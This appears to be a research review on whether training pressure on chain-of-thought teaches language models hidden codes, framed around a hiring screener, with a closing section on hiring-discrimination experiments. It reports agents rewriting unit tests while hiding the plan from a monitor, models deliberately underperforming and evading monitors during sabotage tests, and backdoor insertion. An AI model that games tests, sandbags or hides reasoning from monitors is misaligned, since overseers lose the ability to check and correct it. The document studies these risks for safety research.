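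A model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes each word, are another channel besides text. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a model can finish its reasoning in its activations. These can produce both the CoT and the answer, in which case the CoT may describe the reasoning accurately without affecting the answer. A receiver that gets only a written summary has no access to the sender's activations.

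A model probably settles on a code more easily when it writes and reads with the same weights. Training that changes how it writes a symbol also changes the network that later reads it, and writing and reading start out with the same associations. Two separately trained agents lack these advantages, so a code in a single model is weaker evidence that a sender and receiver would develop one than it might seem, although the two agents only have to convey a known fact.

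### Banning the words a task needs

In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf and colleagues set the reward to task success minus a penalty for writing banned strings. The model normally relied on these strings to reach its answer, and they did not prompt it to use a code.

The experiments used Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, for arithmetic and for a task that involves tracking a coin through a series of flips. They used GenPRM-7B for a theory-of-mind task, which requires working out what people know or believe. The models replaced the banned strings with different wording that kept the information, and went on solving the tasks.

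*Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, a forum post by some of the same researchers, gives more detail on the coin task. A correct final answer earns 1. If the CoT contains n banned strings, the penalty is

1 − e^(−0.075n)

so it never exceeds the reward for a correct answer. These numbers allow the same comparison as in the screening case. A model that reasons openly and is right 98% of the time earns 0.98 minus the penalty, and a model that skips the reasoning and guesses earns about 0.5. Guessing therefore pays better once the CoT contains nine or more banned strings. With only six, open reasoning still earns about 0.62, which beats guessing but falls well short of the 0.98 that an undetected code would earn.

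The researchers ran into the guessing problem in practice. If they applied the full penalty while the model was still verbose, it could shorten its CoT to almost nothing, and its accuracy collapsed. So they applied no penalty for the first ten training steps, then penalised the full names of the coin's two sides, and after twenty steps penalised the abbreviations as well. By then the model had learned to reason tersely, and keeping its written reasoning earned more reward than dropping it.

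Skaf and colleagues used 320 coin-flip prompts to test whether a model that had learned to replace banned words with a code relied on that code to reach its answers. Without intervention, the model was right 98% of the time. They then wrote the start of its CoT, inserting the same coded state after the first flip in every problem, whether or not that state was correct. Accuracy fell to 56% with the symbol for one side of the coin and 55% with the symbol for the other. The forum post reports two further conditions. Inserting only the label that comes before the state left accuracy at 98%, so the interruption itself did not lower accuracy. Inserting a symbol that appeared to mean "unchanged" lowered it to 50%.

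A fixed state is right in about half of the problems, so a model that accepted every inserted state and then tracked the coin correctly would score about 50%. A model that ignored the insertion would still score 98%. Scores of 55% and 56% are consistent with a model that followed the inserted state in roughly nine problems out of ten.

This is good evidence that the model used its coded notes, but weaker evidence that it needed them. Schulz and colleagues, who ran similar checks on their own models, warn that corrupting a trace takes a model outside its normal conditions and shows only which source the model follows when the text and its internal computation disagree. This matters particularly for coin tracking because the final side depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even, which a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, can in principle work out without writing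 down each state. Schulz and colleagues found that the frontier models they tested nearly solve such tasks without written reasoning. They also tried to replicate the small positive result on reasoning in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, where a model tracked a two-valued variable through a few updates, and concluded that it was probably not steganographic reasoning. The small model that Skaf and colleagues used may well depend more on its notes.

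Skaf and colleagues also tested whether the habit extends beyond the banned list by penalising certain names during training, then giving the model problems containing names that had never been penalised. The model disguised the new names too, so it had learned something about names as a class instead of memorising a replacement for each one. The result appears as a plot, without percentages in the text, so it is better evidence that the habit spreads than of how far it spreads. If the same happened in hiring, penalising some words that indicate sex could also change how a model writes about words nobody had listed, and counting how often the filter fires would not reveal this.

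### Runs that failed

The successes took a lot of work. With the final settings for the coin task, only one of three runs reached high accuracy with little penalty, though they differed only in random seed. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* describes runs in which the reward stopped rising while the model was still writing a banned abbreviation, even though changing it to almost any other letter would have raised the reward. This surprised the researchers, who had tuned the training to favour a code. Quick trials with a larger 7-billion-parameter model gave much the same results.

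They attribute this to a lack of exploration. RL can reinforce only what a model produces, and training on such a narrow task had made the model's output almost deterministic. To keep the output varied, they multiplied the training bonus for randomness by twenty and started from a model that already followed instructions. They did not test which of these changes mattered.

The evidence fits the diagnosis fairly well. Successful runs often plateaued and then improved sharply, as expected if the model learned quickly once it had found a code by chance. When the prompt suggested a code, the model learned to use one quickly and consistently. Training also converged faster when the researchers mixed in more ready-made coded solutions. So the model was capable of the highest-reward policy, but training still did not find it in two of the three final runs.

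In multiplication problems, the model used an easier workaround. When the banned list contained a single symbol, the model switched to an ordinary word for the same operation. The researchers extended the list to seven strings and later to about seventy, with candidates supplied by ChatGPT, and each time the model found a way of writing "multiply" that wasn't on the list. In a short logic task, it misspelled the banned word. The researchers conclude that models facing a weak monitor may try wording that relies on ordinary meanings before they learn anything like a pure code.

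### Altered wording and hidden meaning

Schulz and colleagues object that this is not yet steganographic reasoning, because models trained against a list of patterns learn to avoid the flagged words but still reason legibly, rather than hiding their reasoning in text about something else. *NEST*, which tests whether prompted models can conceal reasoning in innocuous text, argues more broadly that existing claims of steganographic CoT confuse it with ciphers, dog whistles and other practices that involve no truly hidden writing.

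The objection is right about multiplication. A different notation for multiplication still plainly means multiplication, so the message has no hidden content. The overseer missed it only because it checked the text against a list. A person reading the CoT would have noticed nothing strange, but would have understood every step.

The coin codes are a closer case. An arbitrary letter stands for the state of the coin, and the letter's ordinary meaning does not reveal that state. The inserted states changed the answers, so later steps were using the letters. The reward is also the likely cause, because the model used the ordinary words before the penalty began and nothing else in training favoured giving them up. The remaining test is whether the overseer misses the message. The codes got past the string matcher, but one commenter on the forum post suggested that some of the letters might just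 abbreviate English words, and that the same model might have detected the trick if the researchers had used it as the monitor. A human reader could also work out the code from a handful of transcripts, because in the published example the final answer appears in plain words directly below the last coded state.

Schulz and colleagues classify these results as encoded reasoning, which they define as illegible but undisguised. That label fits the coin letters much better than the multiplication problems, where the reasoning stayed readable.

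For a company that screens applicants, the distinction matters less if its filter is also a word list, because altered wording would then be enough to get a candidate's sex to the receiver. A company that has people or a capable model read the summaries would notice most of what these small models did. It is less clear how a stronger reader would affect training. Its penalty might push the model towards real concealment, or the model might never find a code good enough to escape detection. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* suggests training against a language-model monitor on tasks that need a CoT, which its researchers had not yet done.

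### Penalising a coding agent for stating its plans

Baker and colleagues used a language model as the overseer, and the reward in their experiment was misspecified. Their agent received a small codebase in which some unit tests (short checks of whether code works) were failing, and it earned the reward when every test passed. The instructions prohibited editing the tests, but the environment allowed it, so the agent could earn the reward by rewriting a test instead of fixing the code.

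The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests as the agent left them but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. This measure would miss an agent that cheated by writing the expected answers into its code, so the recorded rates are lower bounds.

Without a penalty on the chain of thought (CoT), the agent cheated more as training went on and wrote its plans down openly. By halfway through training, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that read only the CoT, identified almost every cheating solution. Baker and colleagues then trained an agent that received a reward only if it passed the tests and GPT-4o did not flag it.

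The penalised agent cheated less than the unpenalised one and wrote more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at what Baker and colleagues call a "fairly high rate", and the monitor's recall, the share of cheating solutions it catches, fell to near zero. They plot the cheating rates but don't give exact numbers. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which summarises the same work, also reports that the monitor missed almost all of the penalised agent's cheating.

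The exact detection figures in Baker and colleagues come from a separate run, in which a more advanced agent trained with no penalty on its CoT. A GPT-4o monitor given both the CoT and the agent's actions caught 95% of the instances of two widespread exploits, while one given only the actions caught 60%. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, caught 12% when given both. An agent can thus get past a weak monitor without any pressure to hide. A low detection rate points to concealment only when the same monitor did well on a comparable agent, as GPT-4o did here.

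OpenAI published a sample from each agent. The unpenalised agent writes that it will make the testing framework skip every test, and then does so. The penalised agent works through what looks like ordinary debugging, then replaces a test's check with a line that does nothing. Its CoT hints at this near the end, where it mentions adapting the test as an alternative to fixing the function, but a reader could easily take this for a legitimate repair.

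Schulz and colleagues object that nobody showed that the agent needed the suppressed reasoning to do its computation. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* makes much the same point about these exploits in a footnote. Disabling a check takes little planning, and the agent can still see the file when it makes the edit. It therefore loses little by leaving its intention unstated, and the sample looks like unfaithful reasoning rather than encoded reasoning.

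Writing down its plan may have made the agent slightly more likely to cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to skip tests after writing about skipping them, and the penalised agent did cheat less. But the reward would explain that drop equally well, because an agent that still writes down its plan to cheat earns nothing from cheating, while a genuine solution earns the full reward.

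The experiment passes two of the four tests for incidental steganography, because the overseer missed the cheating and the comparison with the unpenalised agent indicates that the penalty caused this. The experiment does not establish that the CoT still contained the plan in disguised form, or that later steps used it.

If a monitor fails to detect a model's motive in its CoT, the motive may be either disguised or absent, as Baker and colleagues explain with a hiring example. A model judges Sally to be more qualified than Tim but recommends Tim because it does not want to hire women. Its CoT might omit the reason, give it in French to a monitor that reads only English, or hide it steganographically under an innocent explanation. If another monitor can detect the sexism from the CoT, the information was there, but it may be there even if no monitor can detect it. The researchers used only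 one monitor for the penalised agent, so its CoT could contain traces of the plan that a better monitor would find.

Baker and colleagues also argue that an overseer needs a CoT that explains the decision, whether or not the CoT causes it. That is reasonable for oversight, where an accurate explanation is as useful as the reasoning that produced the decision. For steganography, however, it is still essential to know whether the CoT causes the decision.

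They also compared training against the monitor with using the same monitor only to reject flagged solutions, without training the agent on its output. The system drew up to 32 solutions per problem and kept the first one that GPT-4o accepted. Early in training, the penalised agent produced more genuine solutions than the unpenalised agent and no more accepted cheating. From about a quarter of the way through, the penalised agent's accepted cheating rose quickly, while the unpenalised agent's stayed low. This agrees with the earlier point about frozen screening agents. However, midway through training, the unpenalised agent often failed to produce any acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

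*Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* gives three conditions for training against a monitor to produce steganographic reasoning: the task reward must be exploitable, the monitor must penalise the exploit, and the exploit must be complex enough that the model has to reason about it in writing. Neither set of experiments met all three. The coding environment had an exploitable reward and a monitor, but the exploit was too simple to require written reasoning. Skaf and colleagues chose tasks that called for written reasoning, but rewarded correct answers, which is what a designer would want. The screening case doesn't need a complex exploit, because the receiver has only the text.

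### Postponing the evidence

A penalty can also teach a model to move the evidence out of the overseer's view without encoding it. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short programming problems. Each problem had one visible test and a few hidden ones. Only the visible test counted towards the reward, so the model could earn the reward by writing that test's expected output directly into its code.

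They cut the CoT off at an early point, had a frozen copy of the model answer from there four times, and based the penalty on how often those answers matched the model's final answer rather than on particular words. A high match rate suggests that the model had settled on its answer before reasoning about the problem, as it would when copying an expected output. One version of the penalty used five cut-off points and another used only one, a quarter of the way through. On transcripts from an unpenalised run, both versions separated cheating from honest solutions moderately well, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.73.

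Training then lowered the score but did not reliably reduce the cheating. The table lists the runs in order of cheating and shows the share of solutions at the end of training that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

| Penalty | Median score, every run | Cheating in each run |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 1 | 98% |
| Five cut-off points | 0 | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| One cut-off point | 0 | 9%, 13%, 93% |

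Within each version, the runs differed only in their random seed. In runs with heavy cheating, the model opened with generic planning and filler, and the copied output appeared only after the cut-off. Nothing suggests that the filler carried a message, and the model had no use for one because the visible test stayed in its prompt. The penalty delayed the evidence of cheating, but an overseer who read to the end could still have found it in the code.

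The evidence that the penalty caused the change in timing is fairly strong, partly because a mistake provided three extra runs with almost no penalty. In these runs, Zhou and Tao trained models against a probe, a detector that reads the model's activations. During training, the probe read them at a different point in the text from where the researchers had validated it, and its scores were near zero from the first recorded step. All three models cheated on more than 95% of solutions, and their median early-commitment score stayed at 1, the maximum. The median fell to zero in all six runs with a working penalty and stayed at the maximum in all four without one.

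The evidence on cheating itself is much thinner, with three runs per version. Zhou and Tao also constrained the model only weakly to stay close to the original. Cheating was common under that setting in the *Obfuscation Atlas* experiments, so the rates may not carry over to training with a tighter constraint. Even so, the score was not a usable warning of cheating. In the version with a single cut-off point, the run that cheated on 93% of solutions had an average score of 0.02, while the runs that cheated far less averaged 0.13 and 0.15.

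## How hard it is for models to learn a hidden code

The failed coin-tracking runs showed that a code can fail to appear even when using one would bring the highest reward. Experimenters can separate the difficulty of finding a code from the difficulty of using one by giving a model a code and training the model to use it.

Schulz and colleagues did this with two kinds of task, messaging and reasoning. In both, the model answers an ordinary question while encoding a sequence of hidden values in its answer. In messaging tasks, the prompt lists the values and the model only has to encode them. In reasoning tasks, the model has to work out each value from the one before it. The researchers switched off the model's separate CoT, so it could write its working only in the disguised answer. GPT-5-mini, which was not given the code, rated how suspicious each answer looked on a scale from 1 to 10.

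### Passing on a value and computing in disguise

Under RL, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, learned the messaging task almost perfectly within about a hundred steps. On the reasoning task, it encoded only 69% of the hidden values correctly by step 760, compared with 50% for guessing. A high suspicion rating reduced the reward in the same way in both tasks, so the need to look innocuous does not explain the gap.

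The model encoded the first of the five values correctly, but from the third onwards it was close to guessing. A model that got two values right and guessed the other three would score 70%. Schulz and colleagues think that such models work out the first few values internally and then write them down, which is just messaging. To reason through the text, a model would have to read each value back and build on it.

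A badly chosen code doesn't seem to be the cause. When the model designed its own code, messaging accuracy reached 99% within 140 steps, but reasoning accuracy stayed between 54% and 59% from step 100 through the last test at step 280.

RL might also have failed because the model never produced the right behaviour by chance. Supervised fine-tuning removes that problem by training the model on answers that already contain the correct hidden values. The table shows how many steps each model needed before 95% of its hidden values were correct. One hidden computation was a running total of nine numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by three. The other tracked a ball under five cups as the cups moved. The two computations also used different codes.

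| Model | Running total, messaging | Running total, reasoning | Cups, messaging | Cups, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not by 21,000 | 1,900 | not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not by 2,000 | – | – |

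In six of the eleven comparisons, models learned to reason in disguise, but they needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as for messaging. In the other five they did not learn to, although the researchers stopped two of those runs after only twice the number of steps allotted to messaging.

Progress could also be very uneven. On the running-total task, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got no complete sequences right until step 4,300 and still got fewer than 10% right at about step 9,500. It then passed 90% within roughly 900 steps. RL that rewarded only complete sequences would have had almost nothing to reinforce for most of that time.

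Results from prompting are similar. *NEST* asked 34 models to hide a known sequence of digits in an answer to an everyday question. Claude Opus 4.5 did this without error for sequences of eight single digits, but did much worse with longer sequences and multi-digit numbers. In a separate test, five models had to work covertly through problems, such as sums, that they could normally solve only with written working. Disguised reasoning helped them less than writing 400 full stops before the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with the full stops that it failed to solve with disguised reasoning, and the reverse never happened.

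Schulz and colleagues suspect that models struggle because they must do too much at once. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with one pass through the network for each. To reason in a hidden code, it would have to read back the last hidden value, compute the next, encode it and continue the ordinary answer, all in the same pass. Models easily handle smaller combinations of these tasks. The experiments were not designed to test this explanation, but it fits the results, and *NEST* also attributes the difficulty to the combined load.

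*StegoBench*, a benchmark of 18 ways to hide information in text, finds that supervised training can teach models codes that rely on local word choices, but is far less reliable for codes that require control over the structure of the whole text. Small and mid-sized models often did as well as larger ones on the codes that were learnable, so a company can't assume that a small screening model is too weak to learn one.

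### A task full of arbitrary choices

The one exception to the failures at disguised reasoning was a packing problem from Schulz and colleagues, in which the model tries several random selections of items and reports the most valuable one within the weight limit. The answer is repetitive and contains many choices that hardly matter, so the hidden task barely competes with the open one.

GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to succeed with just a prompt and a few examples. It solved the hidden problem 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without written working. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to encode all nine hidden values correctly within about twenty steps of RL. When the researchers corrupted one value in the text of their two successful RL models, 84% of the later values in one model and 71% in the other were consistent with the error. This is good evidence that both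 models were using the values they had encoded.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B earned reward for each correct hidden value, which no one training a model for ordinary purposes would reward. So the researchers repeated the run and rewarded only the final answer, with the same penalty for looking suspicious. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stayed close to chance for all 40 steps. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30, and its hidden values also became fully accurate, although this training did not reward them.

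This run is the closest of these experiments to incidental emergence, because its reward has the same two parts as in the screening case. The model was rewarded for a correct outcome and penalised for looking suspicious, and it came to use the code because the code improved the outcome. The incentive also favoured using the code. A correct answer kept half of its accuracy reward even at the highest suspicion rating, and about 77% at the run's average rating of 5.2. An inconspicuous guess would have earned 50% on average.

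It still falls short of incidental emergence in two ways. The prompt gave the model the code and a worked example, so the model did not have to discover a code itself. The overseer was also often suspicious. A rating of 5.2 is well above the cut-off of 3 that Schulz and colleagues use elsewhere for calling an answer covert, though ratings had dropped to around 4 when training stopped and might have kept falling.

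### Why these results are an upper bound

In incidental steganography, nobody gives the model a code, asks it to use one, shows it worked examples or rewards it for each hidden value. A model that fails with all this help is unlikely to succeed without it, given a similar amount of training. Results from experiments that provide such help therefore limit how much hidden encoding to expect from a misspecified reward. These experiments measure what a model can learn, but provide little evidence of how likely it is to learn a code unaided.

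This limit is informative for disguised reasoning because models often fail at it, but it rules out very little for messaging, which they learn almost perfectly.

The screening case needs only messaging, and the message is a single two-valued fact, which is shorter than any of the sequences in these experiments. The receiver can use its full capacity to make its prediction after reading the summary. In the worked example, the code only had to be right more than 80% of the time. Some current models already exceed that without further training. Given a code in the prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash encoded 87% of values drawn from five possibilities, and GPT-5-mini gave Gemini's answers an average suspicion rating of 1.2.

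The limit on disguised reasoning is also uncertain. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that an easier code that works in any text might exist, though they consider it unlikely. They trained only models below the frontier and tested the most capable ones only by prompting. In each setting, the more capable model learned to reason in disguise, so training a frontier model more heavily could give a different result.

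Refusals cause another problem for tests that rely on prompts. Claude models often refused requests to hide something, so Schulz and colleagues left them out of most of the prompting tests. *NEST* dropped Claude Opus 4.7 from its reasoning test for a similar reason. A refusal shows that a model recognises such a request and declines it. In the screening case nobody makes such a request, so a tendency to refuse might offer no protection.

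### Attempts in which no code emerged

In the messaging experiments, the decoder was either a program with the code built in or a fresh copy of the model that received a description of the code. The screening receiver gets no description and has to learn what the sender's wording means from its own rewards, while the sender is still changing it.

*Some negative steganography results*, a forum post by Fabien Roger, describes two attempts to train a sender and receiver from this starting point. Both used models that are now many generations old. In the first, Roger gave GPT-2-large the start of a film review and a randomly chosen colour, red or blue. GPT-2-large continued the review, and a second model, BERT, guessed the colour from the text. GPT-2-large earned reward when BERT guessed correctly, and the two models were trained together. After 200 steps, BERT did no better than chance.

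This result provides little evidence about hiding, because the post describes no penalty for openness. GPT-2-large could apparently have succeeded by writing "red" or "blue" in the review, but it did not learn to do so. When Roger first fine-tuned it on some reviews that contained colour-related words, RL made those words more frequent and BERT learned to rely on them. RL therefore strengthened a signal only when fine-tuning had already introduced it.

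Ryan Greenblatt ran the second experiment, which is much closer to the screening case. One copy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the sender, answered requests from users who said whether they were over or under 40. Another copy was fine-tuned to guess the user's age group from the request and the answer. GPT-4-Turbo acted as the overseer and rejected answers that contained an obvious hint. Greenblatt kept the answers that passed and led to a correct guess, fine-tuned the sender on 500 of them, and repeated the process. Performance levelled off after six rounds, and the guesses were never significantly better than chance. Without the overseer, the sender learned to include obvious hints, and the guesses were right more than 70% of the time.

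So the overseer removed open mention of the user's age and no code replaced it, even though a code would have let more answers pass. The likely obstacle is that the receiver must first learn that a cue is informative. In 500 examples, a cue that matches the age 52% of the time differs from chance by less than one standard error, so a model fine-tuned on them could hardly learn to use it. Once the receiver relies on a cue, this method should strengthen it quickly, because the answers that lead to correct guesses are then exactly those in which the cue matches the age.

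Roger warns that these were quick experiments by someone without much expertise in RL, and are not strong evidence about whether steganography emerges naturally. He thinks it very likely that better training would teach a model to pass on one hidden bit. A commenter objected that the experiments lacked a positive control, a version of the setup in which steganography does appear. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the models failed because the skill is difficult or because the setup was faulty. Greenblatt replied that his substitute for RL was quite weak and that this was probably the main reason for the failure.

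Those objections seem right, given later reports of covert messaging emerging under RL. The null results still help anyone designing a test, because they show how easily a small experiment can miss a code that a model would learn with longer or better training.

More recently, researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, to solve programming problems while inserting a backdoor, a deliberate flaw that someone could exploit later. When only its reasoning was monitored, RL taught it to describe a blatant backdoor as harmless. When only its code was monitored, it learned to write subtler backdoors. When both were monitored, it could not use its reasoning to improve the backdoors without revealing what it was doing. The training was far shorter than a commercial RL run, so the result does not show that such runs are safe. Nor does it test whether a model can learn to send hidden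 messages, since the model had to hide its planning rather than a fact it already knew.

### Control over written reasoning

To deliberately hide something in its CoT, a model would need some control over how it words its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduces CoT-Control, a test of this ability. It combines more than 13,000 problems from existing benchmarks with instructions about the CoT, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instructions.

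Across 13 models, scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores slightly. Longer reasoning and RL both lowered scores. One small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during RL on mathematics.

Because control depends so much on length, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports it at given lengths. In reasoning texts that were 10,000 characters long, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the instruction 0.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.2%. OpenAI concluded that the newer model reasoned better but was probably no better at disguising its reasoning.

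These scores offer some reassurance about deliberate concealment but much less about incidental steganography, because RL can reinforce a wording that the model could not have adopted on request. OpenAI similarly warns that low control does not guarantee monitorability, since training pressure applied directly to the CoT could still make it harder to monitor. The test also covers only the CoT, whereas a screening summary is ordinary output. Schulz and colleagues moved their tasks into ordinary output so that poor control over the CoT would not hold the models back.

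### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

The reassuring trend did not last. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its CoT and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The news site Forkast gives control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. These are comparable with the 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking only if the reasoning texts were equally long.

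OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning texts, some nearly empty, which leave out the evidence a monitor needs. When the two models' texts are equally long, much of the gap closes. The gap remains at greater lengths in two sets of tests, in which the testers changed something in the prompt or environment that shifted Astra's answers. Astra's CoT gave a reason that appeared unrelated to the change, which makes the reasoning unfaithful but, like the short texts, not a code.

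A penalty on the CoT also doesn't seem to be responsible. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant part of the training graded the CoT directly. Unlike in earlier models, control rose during RL, and the company is still investigating why. As control rose, Astra also became better at solving problems without any written reasoning. Its CoT therefore became less informative, apparently without the penalty that incidental steganography depends on.

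OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra reasons steganographically, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The system card makes a stronger claim in one place, that current evaluations indicate Astra can't reason this way. The claim that there is no evidence is easier to defend, because testers may fail to elicit a skill simply because they didn't try hard enough.

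Passing on a candidate's sex needs little reasoning, and Astra can hide messages. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra and Sol both hid the same confidential figures in an ordinary document. Monitors that saw only the models' actions caught Astra more often than Sol because Astra usually hid the figures clumsily, while Sol used subtler steganography.

OpenAI also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which suggest that the length of tasks a model can complete without a CoT may have grown about tenfold. A single agent with that ability has even less need for a code in its CoT, but a receiver that sees only a summary still depends on what the sender writes.

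## How often hiring records and human ratings reward a protected attribute

The worked example assumed biased recruiters, with a gap of 50 percentage points between the hiring rates of qualified men and qualified women. Researchers who measure hiring discrimination usually find much smaller gaps. Whether these smaller gaps still reward agents for using a protected attribute depends heavily on how developers score the agents.

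### Field experiments on hiring

A company's own records are a poor measure of label bias, because groups of applicants may differ in qualifications that the records leave out. In correspondence experiments, researchers avoid this problem by sending employers fictitious applications with randomly assigned names that suggest a sex or ethnicity, then counting the replies. Because the names are unrelated to the qualifications, a systematic difference in replies must come from how employers treat the names.

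Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large US companies. They aimed to send each job four pairs of applications, with one distinctively white and one distinctively Black name in each pair. About half the names were female. Within 30 days, employers tried to contact 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

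That average hides large differences between companies. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. For sex, the average gap was almost exactly zero, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. The gap varied more between firms for sex than for race, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points against 1.9. A developer who pooled the records of all these firms would conclude that sex didn't matter, even though a single firm's records might show that it did.

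Kline and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of recent US experiments in which white applicants received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants, compared with 9% more in their own experiment. They suggest that very large employers may discriminate less than smaller ones.

A good deal of evidence also comes from outside the United States. Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026), in *Different Market, Same Treatment?*, combined 2,928 results from correspondence experiments on hiring and rental housing between 2000 and 2024. The results on race and ethnicity came from 33 countries. The ethnic gap in positive responses was about 15% larger in hiring than in housing, or about 7% larger in a separate analysis that corrected for small studies reporting bigger effects. The gap between men and women did not clearly differ between the two markets.

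Results on ethnicity varied somewhat more between studies than between countries, so an employer's country isn't enough to tell how biased its records are. Still, IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* puts ethnic discrimination highest in countries such as France and Sweden and lowest in Germany.

### What the average gap is worth

Suppose the agents predict whether an employer contacted each applicant in the US experiment, and half of the applicants have white names. Most applicants in both groups were not contacted, so the receiver does best by predicting "no contact" for everyone. It is right about 76% of the time whether or not it is told an applicant's ethnicity, so V(A) is zero under right-or-wrong scoring.

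The low contact rate matters more here than the size of the gap. If employers contact fewer than half of the applicants they favour, both groups' contact rates are below one half, however much employers discriminate. Fewer applicants are hired than receive a first contact, so records of hires are even less likely to create pressure in this way.

Real applicants vary more than the fictitious ones did, and some will have close to a 50% chance of being contacted. But a gap of 2.1 points can change the prediction only for applicants within about one point of 50%. If contact chances were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, about 2% of applicants would be in that range, and knowing ethnicity would produce one extra correct prediction for roughly every 9,000 applicants.

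Under logarithmic scoring, the attribute always has some value when contact rates differ. With equal groups, the gain is

H((p₁ + p₂)/2) − (H(p₁) + H(p₂))/2

where p₁ and p₂ are the two contact rates and H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability p. Rates of 25.1% and 23.0% give 0.0004 bits per applicant, about one three-hundredth of what sex was worth in the worked example. Two other US experiments that Kline and colleagues cite found gaps of 2.4 and 2.6 points at lower overall contact rates, which puts the gain at about 0.001 bits.

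Penalties for flagged summaries can easily cancel such a small gain. If the filter deducts 0.3 bits for each flagged summary, even a perfect code does better than no code only if it causes fewer than about one flag per 700 summaries. A code that matches ethnicity 60% of the time would add much less, about 0.00002 bits.

Noise would also obscure the gain during training, even more than in the worked example. The average gain from a perfect code would equal one standard error only with about 2.7 million applicants. That number would fall to about 6,600 if developers scored the same applicants with and without the attribute, but ordinary RL does not do this.

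The attribute is worth somewhat more if the receiver knows which firm each application went to, because it can adjust for that firm's habits. Given the variation between firms, and assuming the same overall contact rate everywhere, ethnicity would be worth about 0.0008 bits and sex about 0.0007. Sex is worth almost nothing in the pooled records, so adding the employer's name to the receiver's input could create a weak incentive to convey sex.

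These calculations cover only the bias that correspondence experiments can detect, and employers may also discriminate after the first contact. By design, the experiments exclude the value that an attribute can have even without label bias, when a summary leaves out relevant qualifications. V(A) in a real system could therefore be well above these figures.

### Balanced records and rankings

The zero under right-or-wrong scoring can disappear if developers balance the records before training. They often do this when an outcome is rare, by dropping some of the rejected applicants or giving them less weight, because otherwise a model can score well by predicting rejection every time. Balancing the records in the US experiment would raise the contact rates to 51.4% for white names and 48.5% for Black names.

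Those rates lie on opposite sides of one half, so the receiver should now predict contact for one group and no contact for the other. Accuracy rises from 50% to 51.4%, which makes V(A) about 0.014. At a penalty of 0.3, a perfect code would score higher than no code as long as it caused flags in fewer than about 5% of summaries. This happens because the developers removed the safe default prediction, not because employers became more biased. Without that default, a code no longer has to pass a threshold to be useful, so one that matches ethnicity 60% of the time would now be worth about 0.003.

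Ranking has a similar effect. Suppose the receiver reads summaries of two equally qualified applicants, one white and one Black, and earns a reward of 1 if the employer contacted the applicant it ranks first. Choosing at random succeeds 24.05% of the time, and always choosing the white applicant succeeds 25.1% of the time. Knowing ethnicity therefore raises the expected reward by about 0.0105 per pair, even though employers contacted only a minority of either group.

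If the sender's wording matches each applicant's ethnicity with probability r, a receiver that follows the wording gains 0.0105(2r − 1). A code that matches ethnicity 55% of the time therefore earns a tenth of the full gain under ranking but about a hundredth under logarithmic scoring, so ranking gives relatively more reward to a code in its early, unreliable stages.

This result depends on ties. When qualifications vary continuously, a small difference in contact rates reverses only the rankings of applicants who were already close. Each reversal gains little, so the total gain again shrinks with the square of the gap. The same applies to balanced records. A screening system that sorts applicants into a few categories is therefore more likely to reward a weak code than one that gives detailed scores, because it produces more ties.

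### Training on one biased firm

A company that builds a screening tool would probably train it on its own records instead of an average across 108 employers. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) named and graded 97 of those firms. The racial gap in contact rates averaged 24% at firms with the worst grade and 3% at firms with the best. Only two firms received the worst grade, but nine did when the grading also accounted for industry.

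Strong preferences by sex were rare. Without the industry adjustment, four firms received grades indicating a strong preference for men and four for women, or about one firm in twelve in total. Kline and colleagues caution that their estimates are not a legal judgment that any firm broke anti-discrimination law.

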